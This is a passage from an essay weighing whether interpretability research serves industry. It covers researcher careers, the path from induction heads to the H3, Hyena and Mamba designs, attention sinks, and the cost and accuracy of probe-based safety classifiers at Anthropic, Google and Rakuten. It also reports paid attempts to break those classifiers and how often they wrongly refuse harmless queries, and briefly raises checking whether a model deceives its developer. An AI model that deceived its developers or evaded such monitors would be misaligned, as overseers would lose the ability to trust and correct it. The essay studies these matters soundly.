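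Government is another possible employer. The UK's AI Security Institute provides mentors for MATS, and many respondents to the 2024 survey were considering government or policy work. But MATS has not published how many alumni joined government institutes or how many of those alumni work on interpretability.

MATS also offers a residency of 6 to 24 months for up to 30 people a year who want to pursue their own research, with a salary of $155,000 to $285,000 a year. An Anthropic fellow's stipend is equivalent to about $200,000 a year, so a researcher would not necessarily earn less by staying independent. The difference in pay is larger for senior people. Anthropic has started a residency for professors, technical founders and senior engineers that pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, all of it well above the top of the MATS range.

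University posts are harder to get. A permanent research post at a university normally requires a PhD, but only 20% of the respondents in 2024 had one, and 40% had no degree beyond a bachelor's. One respondent at a university was a postdoctoral researcher who worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. Many others planned to pursue academia, but in recent years most new AI PhDs in the United States have gone into industry.

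Independent research is possible, as the 29% in the survey showed, but not everyone can sustain it as a career, which makes a steady job at a developer more attractive. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and had found living on short grants too stressful to continue. Another described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

Interpretability researchers have less technical need to join a company than some other safety researchers. MATS fellows and outside groups keep producing excellent papers on open models, Kidd said, while other safety research, such as testing whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, depends more on access to the newest models. The bigger shortage for interpretability outside the companies seems to be of permanent jobs and senior people to supervise newcomers.

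## Whether interpretability has made models more capable

Interpretability could help companies build stronger models through both its findings and the people it trains. The LessWrong user plex argued this in 2024 in *A rocket interpretability analogy*, which compares interpretability to the space race. Plex was surprised that the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak, until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. Scientists could help to build missiles while telling themselves they were working on a great scientific endeavour.

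plex thinks interpretability researchers may be in a similar position. A company that can see inside its models can notice where they work inefficiently and fix them. Researchers who want to save the world may therefore be building tools that companies use to make better products, and so bringing dangerous systems closer.

plex also thinks this explains why interpretability has come to dominate alignment research. That would require companies to expect a benefit, and they could expect one that never arrives. So even if interpretability has not yet improved any models, plex could still be right about why companies pay for it.

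By 2023, safety researchers were worried that interpretability could make models more capable. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argued that understanding a system better makes it easier to improve. They thought that interpretability had so far produced very few gains in capabilities, because most advances came from high-level insights plus trial and error. They didn't find this very reassuring, because they expected interpretability to become useful for capabilities at about the same rate as for alignment. The small effect so far might only mean that the tools were still poor. They recommended showing risky findings to a few trusted people and organisations first, and publishing the rest widely.

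The researchers consulted on this question disagreed. One, who gave only the name Lucius, thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand that was roughly as good as GPT-2, and that this understanding could also lead to massive capability gains. Stephen Casper replied that many interpretability techniques make a network worse at its task. Neel Nanda wanted most work published, but worried about findings that could directly help capabilities researchers, such as induction heads.

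### Induction heads and the recall test

An induction head is a part of a language model that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. If "Harry Potter" appears and "Harry" appears later, the induction head pushes the model to predict "Potter". Researchers at Anthropic argued in 2022 that this mechanism accounts for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

Induction heads rely on attention, an operation that compares each token (a word or part of a word) with earlier tokens and copies information from those that match. Two layers of attention are enough. The first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Potter" is marked as following "Harry". The second layer matches the new "Harry" to that record and copies "Potter".

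Transformers, the standard design for language models, use attention in every layer. Attention takes much more computation on long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this growth by processing a text in order and keeping a running summary of fixed size. In 2022 they were already very good at audio but worse than Transformers at language.

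To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, gave small models two artificial tasks, citing Anthropic's work on induction heads as the inspiration. One of the tasks, associative recall, looks like this:

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a → ?

The answer is 2, because 2 followed "a" the first time. The other task, called the induction head task, was simpler. The model had to recall the token that had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence.

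| Two-layer model | Induction head task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
| Gated State Spaces (state-space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 (the new design) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The older state-space layers update their summary by a fixed rule:

new summary = A × old summary + B × current token

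A and B do not change after training, so the layer handles the 2 the same way whether it follows "a" or "c", and it has no direct way to compare the last "a" with the first.

H3 adds what was missing with a short-term memory that holds the last few tokens, a long-term memory that can keep a token for the rest of the text, and two multiplications that act as gates. In the part of an H3 layer that handles the key "a", the short-term memory shows that the token before the 2 was "a", so the first gate opens and the 2 goes into long-term memory. When the model reads the 4, the previous token was "c", so the gate stays shut. At the final "a", the second gate opens and releases the 2.

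### What H3 gained on real text

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

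On its own, H3, a layer designed specifically to pass the recall tests, closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer.

The hybrid results are less impressive for H3. With two attention layers added, H3 beat the Transformer by 1.0 point, but the older design with the same addition beat the Transformer by 0.8. So the H3 layer explains only about a fifth of the hybrid's lead, and that 0.2-point difference could partly be chance. A small difference makes sense because two attention layers can do associative recall without help.

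The hybrid also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a Transformer of similar size, but that speed comes from the running summary, which state-space models had before anyone tested them on recall. Fu and colleagues also wrote a new algorithm to speed up training by using the chip's memory more efficiently, and it didn't draw on interpretability either.

*Interpretability externalities case study* (Wache, 2023) presented H3 as a real example of a danger that had seemed mostly theoretical. Chan replied that concern about H3 was one reason for the post with Hobbhahn, but that H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Chan said other researchers had credited interpretability for their advances before, but knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or still worked when scaled up.

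### From H3 to Hyena and Mamba

Within a few months, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) generalised H3 in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They tested designs on a larger set of small tasks, including recall, counting and arithmetic, which they called "mechanistic interpretability benchmarks". plex's post quotes this paper as its evidence. At 355 million parameters, Hyena matched a Transformer's perplexity with about 20% less training compute. Poli and colleagues also found that designs ranked in the same order on the small tasks as on real text. If that holds generally, a researcher can reject a bad design after a small experiment, without training a full language model.

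Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models under the same conditions and found that H3 and Hyena still performed worse than attention-based models. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could predict by recalling an earlier phrase. On these tokens, a 70-million-parameter Transformer did better than a 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena model.

The designs had passed the recall test because the test was too easy. It required only one recall per sequence, from a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens, whereas ordinary text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. Arora and colleagues wrote a harder version. The work on induction heads had identified the right weakness, but engineers who optimised for a simplified version of the problem got only part of the benefit.

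Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made the model's update rule depend on the current token, so that the model could store relevant information and ignore the rest. Their two running examples of why a model needs this were induction heads and a copying task with irrelevant tokens scattered through it. On the copying task, Mamba scored 99.8%, H3 57.0% and Hyena 30.1%. On the induction task, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens was still perfectly accurate on sequences of about a million. A Mamba language model with about three billion parameters generally matched Transformers twice its size.

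### How much of this was due to interpretability

The researchers who used Anthropic's finding did not work for Anthropic. Fu, Poli and most of their colleagues were at Stanford, Gu was at Carnegie Mellon, and Dao was at Princeton. The H3 and Hyena papers acknowledge support from public agencies and more than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft and Intel, but not Anthropic. Anthropic's interpretability team published the finding, and academics used it to design faster models that anyone could copy. This is plex's chain from interpretability to capabilities, but it gave Anthropic no special advantage.

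Associative recall was also much older than the research on induction heads. Arora and colleagues trace the idea to work on memory from 1969, and neural network researchers were using tests of it by 2014. Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper. The induction heads research added a reason to think that this test mattered for language. That is useful, but somebody comparing the errors of the two kinds of model, as Arora and colleagues later did, would probably have noticed the same weakness.

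*Zoology* provides a rough check on whether interpretability has made models more capable. At about 360 million parameters, it reports perplexities (lower is better) of 9.44 for attention, 9.79 for RWKV, 10.07 for Hyena and 10.38 for H3. Gu and Dao trace RWKV to an earlier attempt to approximate attention, not to the recall tests, yet it did slightly better than Hyena and H3, the two designs most closely tied to interpretability. This is only one comparison at a small scale, and RWKV had the same trouble with recall.

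Interpretability contributed even less to Mamba's design. Gu and Dao point out that the gates in older recurrent networks were already a form of their selection mechanism, and that earlier researchers had tried special cases of it in state-space models. Most had avoided the mechanism because it ruled out the usual fast way of computing the result. Gu and Dao got around this with an algorithm that keeps the model's large running summary in the fastest part of the chip's memory. Designing it required extensive knowledge of graphics processors but no understanding of the inside of a trained model.

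My best reading of the record would be that induction heads gave these designers a clearer target and perhaps saved them some time.

### The designs in use by 2026

Chan's doubt about scaling now looks wrong. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that NVIDIA built mostly from layers of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, with a few attention layers. The largest, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), has 550 billion parameters. In NVIDIA's tests, it was about as accurate as three other large open models and produced text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast.

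Not all of that can be credited to Mamba, let alone to interpretability. The model also uses low-precision arithmetic, predicts several tokens at once and activates only a tenth of its parameters for each token. NVIDIA ran its own model and the competing models on different software. The report does not isolate the effect of the Mamba layers.

Some of the largest open models now use a related approach. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters built on Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. It also replaces the full record of the text with a fixed-size summary. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* shows that the model keeps an ordinary kind of attention in about every fourth layer. Linear attention is older than H3 and helped inspire it, so Kimi K3 is better evidence that more efficient alternatives to attention work at scale than it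 is that interpretability produced them.

These models keep some attention layers, as the H3 hybrid did. But Fu and colleagues compared the H3 hybrid with an earlier one, so the idea of combining attention with another kind of layer did not come from induction heads.

The recall tests seem to have lasted better than H3. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (2026) compares new designs on the harder test from *Zoology* and on a long-range induction task, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) is mainly about recall. Any lasting influence of interpretability on these architectures is probably in what designers choose to test.

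### Attention sinks

Another possible case began with a memory problem. A chatbot keeps a record of every token in a conversation, and this record grows until it fills the available memory. When engineers deleted the oldest tokens to free up space, the model's output quickly got much worse.

In 2023, researchers at MIT, Meta and elsewhere found out why deleting the first few tokens of a text disrupts how a language model processes the rest. Each token's attention to the tokens before it has to add up to 100%. When there is nothing useful to attend to, the model puts the surplus on the first few tokens, whatever they are. The researchers called these tokens attention sinks. Deleting them shifts the surplus to other tokens, which causes the disruption.

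StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens, which act as attention sinks, along with the most recent ones, and deletes those in between. It ran up to 22.2 times as fast as the earlier method that preserved quality, which recomputed the recent text for every new token. The gain is limited because the model can no longer use the deleted text. The idea spread to OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in 2025, which have a learned equivalent of a sink built into each attention head.

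Here the insight explains nearly all of the gain, since the method consists almost entirely of keeping a few tokens. The field may not have needed this discovery, since the engineer Evan Miller had proposed a similar change to attention in a blog post two months earlier, mainly by reasoning about the formula.

Whether any of this counts as interpretability depends on how broadly one uses the word. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) accepts that such studies are often ad hoc and rely on intuition, but counts them as interpretability because they analyse how networks behave. This seems fair, since the work on attention sinks explains something about how a trained model behaves.

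However, the broad definition makes plex's claim too easy to satisfy. Anyone who improves a model looks at what it is doing wrong, and engineers would do that even if no safety researcher had ever studied interpretability. plex worries about idealistic researchers whose work advances capabilities, but the StreamingLLM researchers openly aimed to make chatbots cheaper to run.

### The dispute over counterfactual contribution

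In the comments on plex's post, one critic wrote that nobody had used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened otherwise. The critic had not looked closely at Hyena, but assumed that papers offering substitutes for attention that need less compute were bad until proven otherwise. They also thought a paper that introduces a technique is poor evidence that the technique works. They added that, if anything, this lack of usefulness might have made interpretability less popular.

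The critic's low opinion of substitutes for attention that need less compute looks too pessimistic now that models with hundreds of billions of parameters use them. The critic's main claim holds up better. Interpretability contributed something in each documented case, but either the idea was partly available elsewhere or most of the gain came from other work.

Few single papers in machine learning would count as both "major" and "counterfactual", though, because several groups are usually close to the same discovery. The critic was also talking about the past, and expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved. Companies such as Goodfire have begun to use signals from a model's internals in training, which is a more direct way to improve a model than inspiring a new architecture.

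Potts gives a longer list of successes. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image a network relied on, and used it to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. This closely matches what plex describes, but it happened before the safety community took up the subject. Potts also credits research on induction heads with leading to the H3 design and the later BASED design, and the study of extra "register" tokens with improving vision models. Potts mentions these examples briefly and does not estimate what would have happened without the research.

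Potts works on interpretability and wrote the essay for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic, and so has a reason to find successes. The essay advises the field to make more concrete improvements to models and to diversify away from AI safety. Potts is a university researcher asking for more of what plex fears, so this pressure doesn't come only from companies.

Another commenter thought the critic was looking for the wrong kind of effect. They argued that Chris Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks, and that this must have improved many decisions that nobody could trace back to it. A good linear algebra textbook has a similar influence. The critic doubted that the most useful intuitions came from interpretability, and added that companies have little incentive to pay for benefits that spread to everyone. The point about incentives is a good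 reply to plex in particular, because if interpretability mostly helps by educating the whole field, a developer's rivals gain as much as the developer does.

Even if capabilities researchers gain little from interpretability, they may gain more than alignment researchers. One participant in the discussion of Wache's post said that attempts to use interpretability for capabilities were better and far more numerous than attempts to use it for alignment, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier. Another replied that one more method is worth little to a field that already has plenty, but could be worth a lot to a field that has none. Counting papers would not settle the disagreement, because a count does not measure how much each method helps its field.

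### What companies do not publish

plex asked the critic a harder question: how sure were they that they would know? If a developer had used interpretability to make training more efficient, it would have every reason to keep this from its rivals. The critic hinted at knowledge they could not share, and said that the most important intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere. Outsiders have to take that on trust.

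The well-documented cases come from people who publish their designs. Fu and colleagues released their code, and NVIDIA released the training recipe for Nemotron 3 Ultra and much of its data. Most of 2025's notable models came without training code, so outsiders cannot check how far the strongest closed models use any of these ideas, or why their designers chose them.

Papers that credit interpretability for a new design are not very reliable evidence either. Academics have a reason to link their designs to fashionable findings, and a paper's introduction simplifies how the work happened. Companies have a reason to keep quiet about what helped them. The public record may therefore overstate how much interpretability helped with H3 and understate how much it has helped frontier developers.

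What developers choose to publish provides some indirect evidence. Anthropic publishes a great deal of interpretability research, including tools that work on other companies' models. A company that saw these findings as a major source of better models would probably guard them more closely. But it could publish its general methods and keep a few valuable applications secret, so this is only weak evidence that interpretability has not made models much more capable.

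Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's interpretability team was under to help with capabilities. One guessed there was a lot, mostly because people like to produce work that excites their colleagues. Another thought the team chose its research directions almost freely and that any influence came through hiring and culture. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

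To settle the question, researchers would need a developer's internal records of who proposed a change, what that person had read or measured beforehand, and how the model performed with and without it. Former employees could supply some of this if their contracts allow it. If researchers followed the caution that Hobbhahn and Chan recommend, evidence would be even scarcer, because they would share the findings most likely to improve models only with trusted people, some of whom work for the companies that could use them.

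## Measured value of interpretability tools in commercial products

Companies seldom publish what helped them build a stronger model, but several have published tests of interpretability tools in their products. These tests give some idea of what the tools are worth to a company.

At least one developer has said that it hopes to profit from interpretability tools. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would be "trying to apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model whose reasoning nobody can follow.

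Amodei made this remark while urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and he told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more themselves. The remark was partly a taunt, and most of the essay is about the dangers of models that nobody understands. But the remark is still direct evidence of a commercial motive, which critics usually have to infer.

A motive doesn't show that the tools are worth much more than the next best way of doing the same job.

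### Why a probe costs so little

Developers screen what people ask of their models, for example to catch requests for help with weapons. One method is to have a second language model read every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed. The model computes these numbers for every token at every layer to write a reply, and normally discards them afterwards. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A high total means the conversation looks suspicious.

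Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, give an example. They take a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, and count one multiplication and one addition for each activation:

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many as the probe.

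### What the probe saved Anthropic

Anthropic uses a filter to screen conversations for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, compare four versions of the filter. The costs in this table are relative to the oldest version.

| Version | What reads the conversation | Relative cost | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
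| Oldest | One model reads the prompt and another reads the reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One model reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | A small model reads everything and a larger one checks about 10% | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | A probe screens everything and a larger model checks about 5.5% | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The cost of a two-stage filter is the cost of the first stage plus the cost of the second stage on whatever share of traffic reaches it. In the version without a probe, the small model costs about a third as much as the larger one. If C is what the larger model would cost on all traffic, then:

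C/3 + 0.10 × C = 27.8, so C ≈ 64

With a probe, the first stage costs almost nothing:

0 + 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5

This matches the reported figure. Of the 24 points that the probe version saves, about 21 come from no longer running the small model and about 3 from sending less traffic to the larger one.

The paper's headline figure is a fortyfold reduction in cost relative to the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Much of that reduction came from using two stages and newer models. The probe itself cut cost about eightfold, which is still a large reduction.

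Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first published filter added 23.7% to the cost of running a model and the new one adds about 1%. If the oldest version in the table cost about as much as that first filter, the two-stage filter without a probe would have added about 6.6%. The probe would then save a company $5 to $6 for every $100 it spends on running the model. A company that spent $1 billion a year running models with this kind of filter would save over $50 million, more than Open Philanthropy planned to spend on its 2025 call for safety research.

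The gains in accuracy are less clear. Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the version without a probe refused only 0.036% of them, so adding the probe seems to have slightly increased refusals. The difference may only reflect where the researchers set the threshold. The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long "shadow" deployment, in which the filter scored real traffic without blocking anything.

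Anthropic also paid people to try to break each version. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the version with a probe, and five in 569,000 attempts on the version without one. At the second rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two weaknesses on average, so these results don't show which version is harder to break. On a fixed set of about 7,000 test conversations, however, the probe and a small classifier together did substantially better than either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes.

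How much of the saving is due to interpretability is debatable. Anthropic says the probes build on its interpretability research, but training a probe takes only labelled examples and access to the activations, without any need to understand what the activations mean. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes back to 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the saving comes mainly from reusing the model's work. A probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Retraining just the main model's last layer as a filter, which few people would call interpretability, did about as well as a separate classifier that added 25% to the running cost. The researchers put the retrained layer's own cost at roughly 4%.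 These costs are only illustrative, because the researchers withheld the true ones "for commercial reasons".

### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind built probes to detect when people ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues compared the probes with three Gemini models prompted to do the same job.

The main measure is a weighted average of different kinds of error. A false alarm on ordinary traffic has a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless question about security 2. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because nearly all traffic is harmless.

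| Classifier | Weighted error | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.01% |
| Probe chosen by the team | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.37% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.69% |

The chosen probe was somewhat less accurate than Flash and Pro but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Reaching that accuracy took substantial engineering. The simplest probe had more than twice the chosen probe's error rate and missed far more attacks in very long prompts and multi-turn conversations.

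The ranking depends on how heavily missed attacks are weighted. With a weight of 1 instead of 5, the probe has the lowest error at 0.88%, compared with 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. The team used this weighting early in the project but dropped it because the resulting classifiers missed too many attacks.

The most attractive option for a company is to let the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to Flash. This gives a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy may not be real. The saving surely is, though its exact size is uncertain. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and either share would normally cost more than a fiftieth of what Flash alone costs, unless those prompts were short.

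This research informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. Google has not published the probes' error rates or savings on real traffic, so the evidence for their value comes from these tests.

### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company with 44 million monthly users in Japan, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, Rakuten aimed to stop this data from reaching the outside companies that provide the models.

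Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the filter. A separate open model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message. A sparse autoencoder splits the model's activity into 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to decide whether each token is personal data. For privacy reasons, the team trained the classifier entirely on invented messages, in English and Japanese, and tested it on real ones.

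Goodfire compared this with several alternatives:

- **Large models with instructions to find personal data.** The filter did about as well as GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, at between a tenth and a five-hundredth of the cost. (The marketing page puts the lower end of the saving at 15 times instead of 10.)
- **The same Llama model with instructions.** It scored 51% on F1, a measure that combines how much personal data a method finds with how often its flags are right. The filter scored 96%.
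- **Probes on the raw activity, without a sparse autoencoder.** These found less of the personal data in real messages.
- **DeBERTa, a much smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.** It found as many complete items of personal data as the filter did, and did better when a partial match counted.

DeBERTa is the most important comparison for commercial value, because fine-tuning a small model is an ordinary way to build such a filter. Interpretability gave Rakuten no gain in accuracy over DeBERTa. Goodfire doesn't report what DeBERTa costs to run, but a much smaller model is probably cheaper. Probes are usually cheap to run because they reuse the activations of the model that answers the customer, but Rakuten's filter runs an extra model.

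Goodfire acknowledges this and says companies shouldn't use probes in some contexts. It argues that probes are useful because they are flexible. Once the extra model is running, a company can add a probe for another kind of data at almost no cost, without affecting the existing ones. Engineers can also inspect the features to check that a probe isn't relying on a coincidental pattern in the training data. Both advantages are plausible, but Goodfire doesn't measure either.

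The result for sparse autoencoders surprised Goodfire, because earlier tests, including Google DeepMind's, had mostly found that they did not improve probes. The Japanese text may explain part of the result, since on English text alone, probes on raw activity did better than probes using sparse autoencoders.

### AxBench and the case for just asking

All three deployments use a model's internals to detect something. A company might also want to change its model's behavior by steering it. The best-known test of steering is AxBench, which Stanford researchers released in January 2025.

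Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took two small open models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and tried to make each bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each model. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the request and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

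score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero, so an answer that discusses the concept at length but ignores the request scores zero.

AxBench also tests detection, meaning how well each method can tell texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

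| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new steering method | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

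LoReFT and LoRA fine-tune a model by training a small number of extra parameters. Difference in means takes the average activity on texts with a concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction.

Prompting was the best steering method by a wide margin, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Its average score rose from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the sparse autoencoder's score barely changed. Commercial models are far larger than either and generally better at following instructions, so the gap may be even wider in real products. Prompting also needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

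Probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. This fits the deployments, which all use probes for detection. Counting words did nearly as well in the detection test, but a language model wrote the test texts, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart by word counts.

Wu and colleagues concede that poor labels caused some of the sparse autoencoder's weak results. A language model had written a description of each feature, and many of these descriptions were shallow or wrong. When the researchers instead used labelled examples to pick a feature for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

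Later studies have improved the picture for steering:

- *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on what the model writes, and nearly tripled the sparse autoencoder's steering scores on the 9-billion-parameter model.
- *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) suggested that AxBench's training data put methods that need training at a disadvantage against prompting, which needs none.
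- Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled features using the tags that people put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Their best features steered about as well as LoRA, though still worse than prompting.
- *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to imitate what a prompt does to the model's activity. It beat both prompting and LoRA on the two parts of AxBench that it reports.

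The result from Jørgensen and Hansen is a little weaker than it sounds because they compared their method's highest-ranked features with LoRA's old score on different concepts. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and think this makes it less useful in production than in research.

*Steer Like the LLM* changes the evidence most, because it shows that prompting no longer beats every method that works on a model's internals. It also found that models followed instructions better with steering and prompting combined than with prompting alone, though some models became less coherent. But its steering method isn't a sparse autoencoder, and the evidence for sparse autoencoders remains weak on other tests. According to *CLaS-Bench* (2026), methods trained on labelled examples beat sparse autoencoders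 on the MIB benchmark at locating the parts of a model that cause its behaviour.

These results matter for the capture argument because sparse autoencoders took up so much of the field's effort after 2023. If companies backed them for use in products, they mostly chose the wrong tool, since only one of the three deployments, Rakuten's, uses one. Companies may still have had a commercial motive, because they may have expected more than they got, but actual commercial success can't explain the method's popularity.

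AxBench fits poorly with a simple story of industry capture. Open Philanthropy helped to fund it, and Potts, who co-wrote it, later defended interpretability's record against sceptics.

### Revenue, reputation and regulation

Lower running costs are the only commercial benefit that anyone has measured well, and companies mostly report these savings as ratios instead of dollar amounts. Interpretability could also bring in revenue, improve a company's reputation or prepare it for regulation.

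None of the deployments shows whether interpretability raises revenue, either because customers pay more for a model or because they choose it over a rival. Goodfire supplied the filter to Rakuten as a customer, but its account of the filter gives no price. Amodei's hope of selling explanations is also untested in these cases, since a probe can flag a message but doesn't give a reason that a lender could put in a letter to a rejected applicant.

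Golden Gate Claude is the best example of a possible benefit to reputation. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The model then kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. Amodei calls this the most memorable use of the method. It was excellent publicity because it made obscure research funny and easy to understand.

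Golden Gate Claude would make a terrible product. On AxBench, a model like this would get full marks for including the concept but poor marks for following the user's request. A demonstration can therefore help a company's reputation even if the method has no practical use. Nobody seems to have measured whether Golden Gate Claude brought Anthropic customers, recruits or goodwill from politicians. Delaney and colleagues expected interpretability to help mainly with hiring, and a company could test this by asking new recruits what attracted them.

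Readiness for regulation is the benefit closest to Amodei's mortgage example. To measure it, a company would have to show that a regulator or court accepted an explanation drawn from a model's internals but would have rejected an ordinary one. None of these sources reports such a case. A company would find this hard to show with methods that give little insight on most prompts, as those in the Dallas study do.

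Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring them to examine their models' internals, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify. The disclosure rule would help a company with a strong interpretability team, such as Anthropic, by making it look good. The rule might still be sensible, and a company with nothing to gain from it could propose the same thing.

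### When commercial and safety uses come apart

A filter that catches requests for help with weapons is a safety measure, even if it also saves money. Cunningham and colleagues say that the cost and refusal rate of Anthropic's first filter limited where the company could use it. A cheaper filter can cover more conversations, so the commercial and safety benefits probably go together in this case. Rakuten's filter likewise protects both customers and the company.

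A probe could save a company money but reduce safety if it replaced something better. On Google's main measure, switching from Flash to the probe alone would save nearly the whole cost of screening but raise the error from 2.04% to 2.64%. A company already running Flash on every prompt would save money and lose some safety, while a company with no filter would become safer at very little cost. Outsiders therefore need to know what a probe replaced to judge its deployment.

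Commercial pressure could also affect the choice of threshold, because false alarms annoy paying customers while missed attacks mostly hurt other people. A company might gradually make its filter less sensitive without any change in the technology that the public could see. A record of the thresholds over time, with the reasons for each change, would reveal this. The little evidence available suggests the opposite, since Google's researchers increased the weight they gave to missed attacks.

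Companies can use interpretability for commercial work that has little to do with safety, such as steering a shopping assistant to sound warmer, or for safety work that has no obvious customers, such as checking whether a model is deceiving its developer. If a company kept moving staff from the safety work to the commercial work while still describing all of it as safety research, that would also be good evidence of capture. Companies don't publish budgets in enough detail to show whether this happens.

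The hardest test would be an interpretability result that threatened a company's revenue, such as signs of deception in its best model just before launch. Delaying the launch would show that the company valued the tool for more than savings. The published deployments don't test this because acting on their results puts so little revenue at risk. Anthropic's filter, for instance, refuses about one query in 2,000.

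## Goodfire, a company built on interpretability

Goodfire, which built Rakuten's filter for personal data, is a San Francisco company whose whole business is interpretability. Anthropic has invested in it, several of its best-known researchers used to work for frontier developers, and in 2026 OpenAI considered buying it. Its customers pay it to look inside their models and improve them. Goodfire therefore involves all three routes to industry capture that critics point to, which are funding, careers and commercial benefit.

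### Founders and investors

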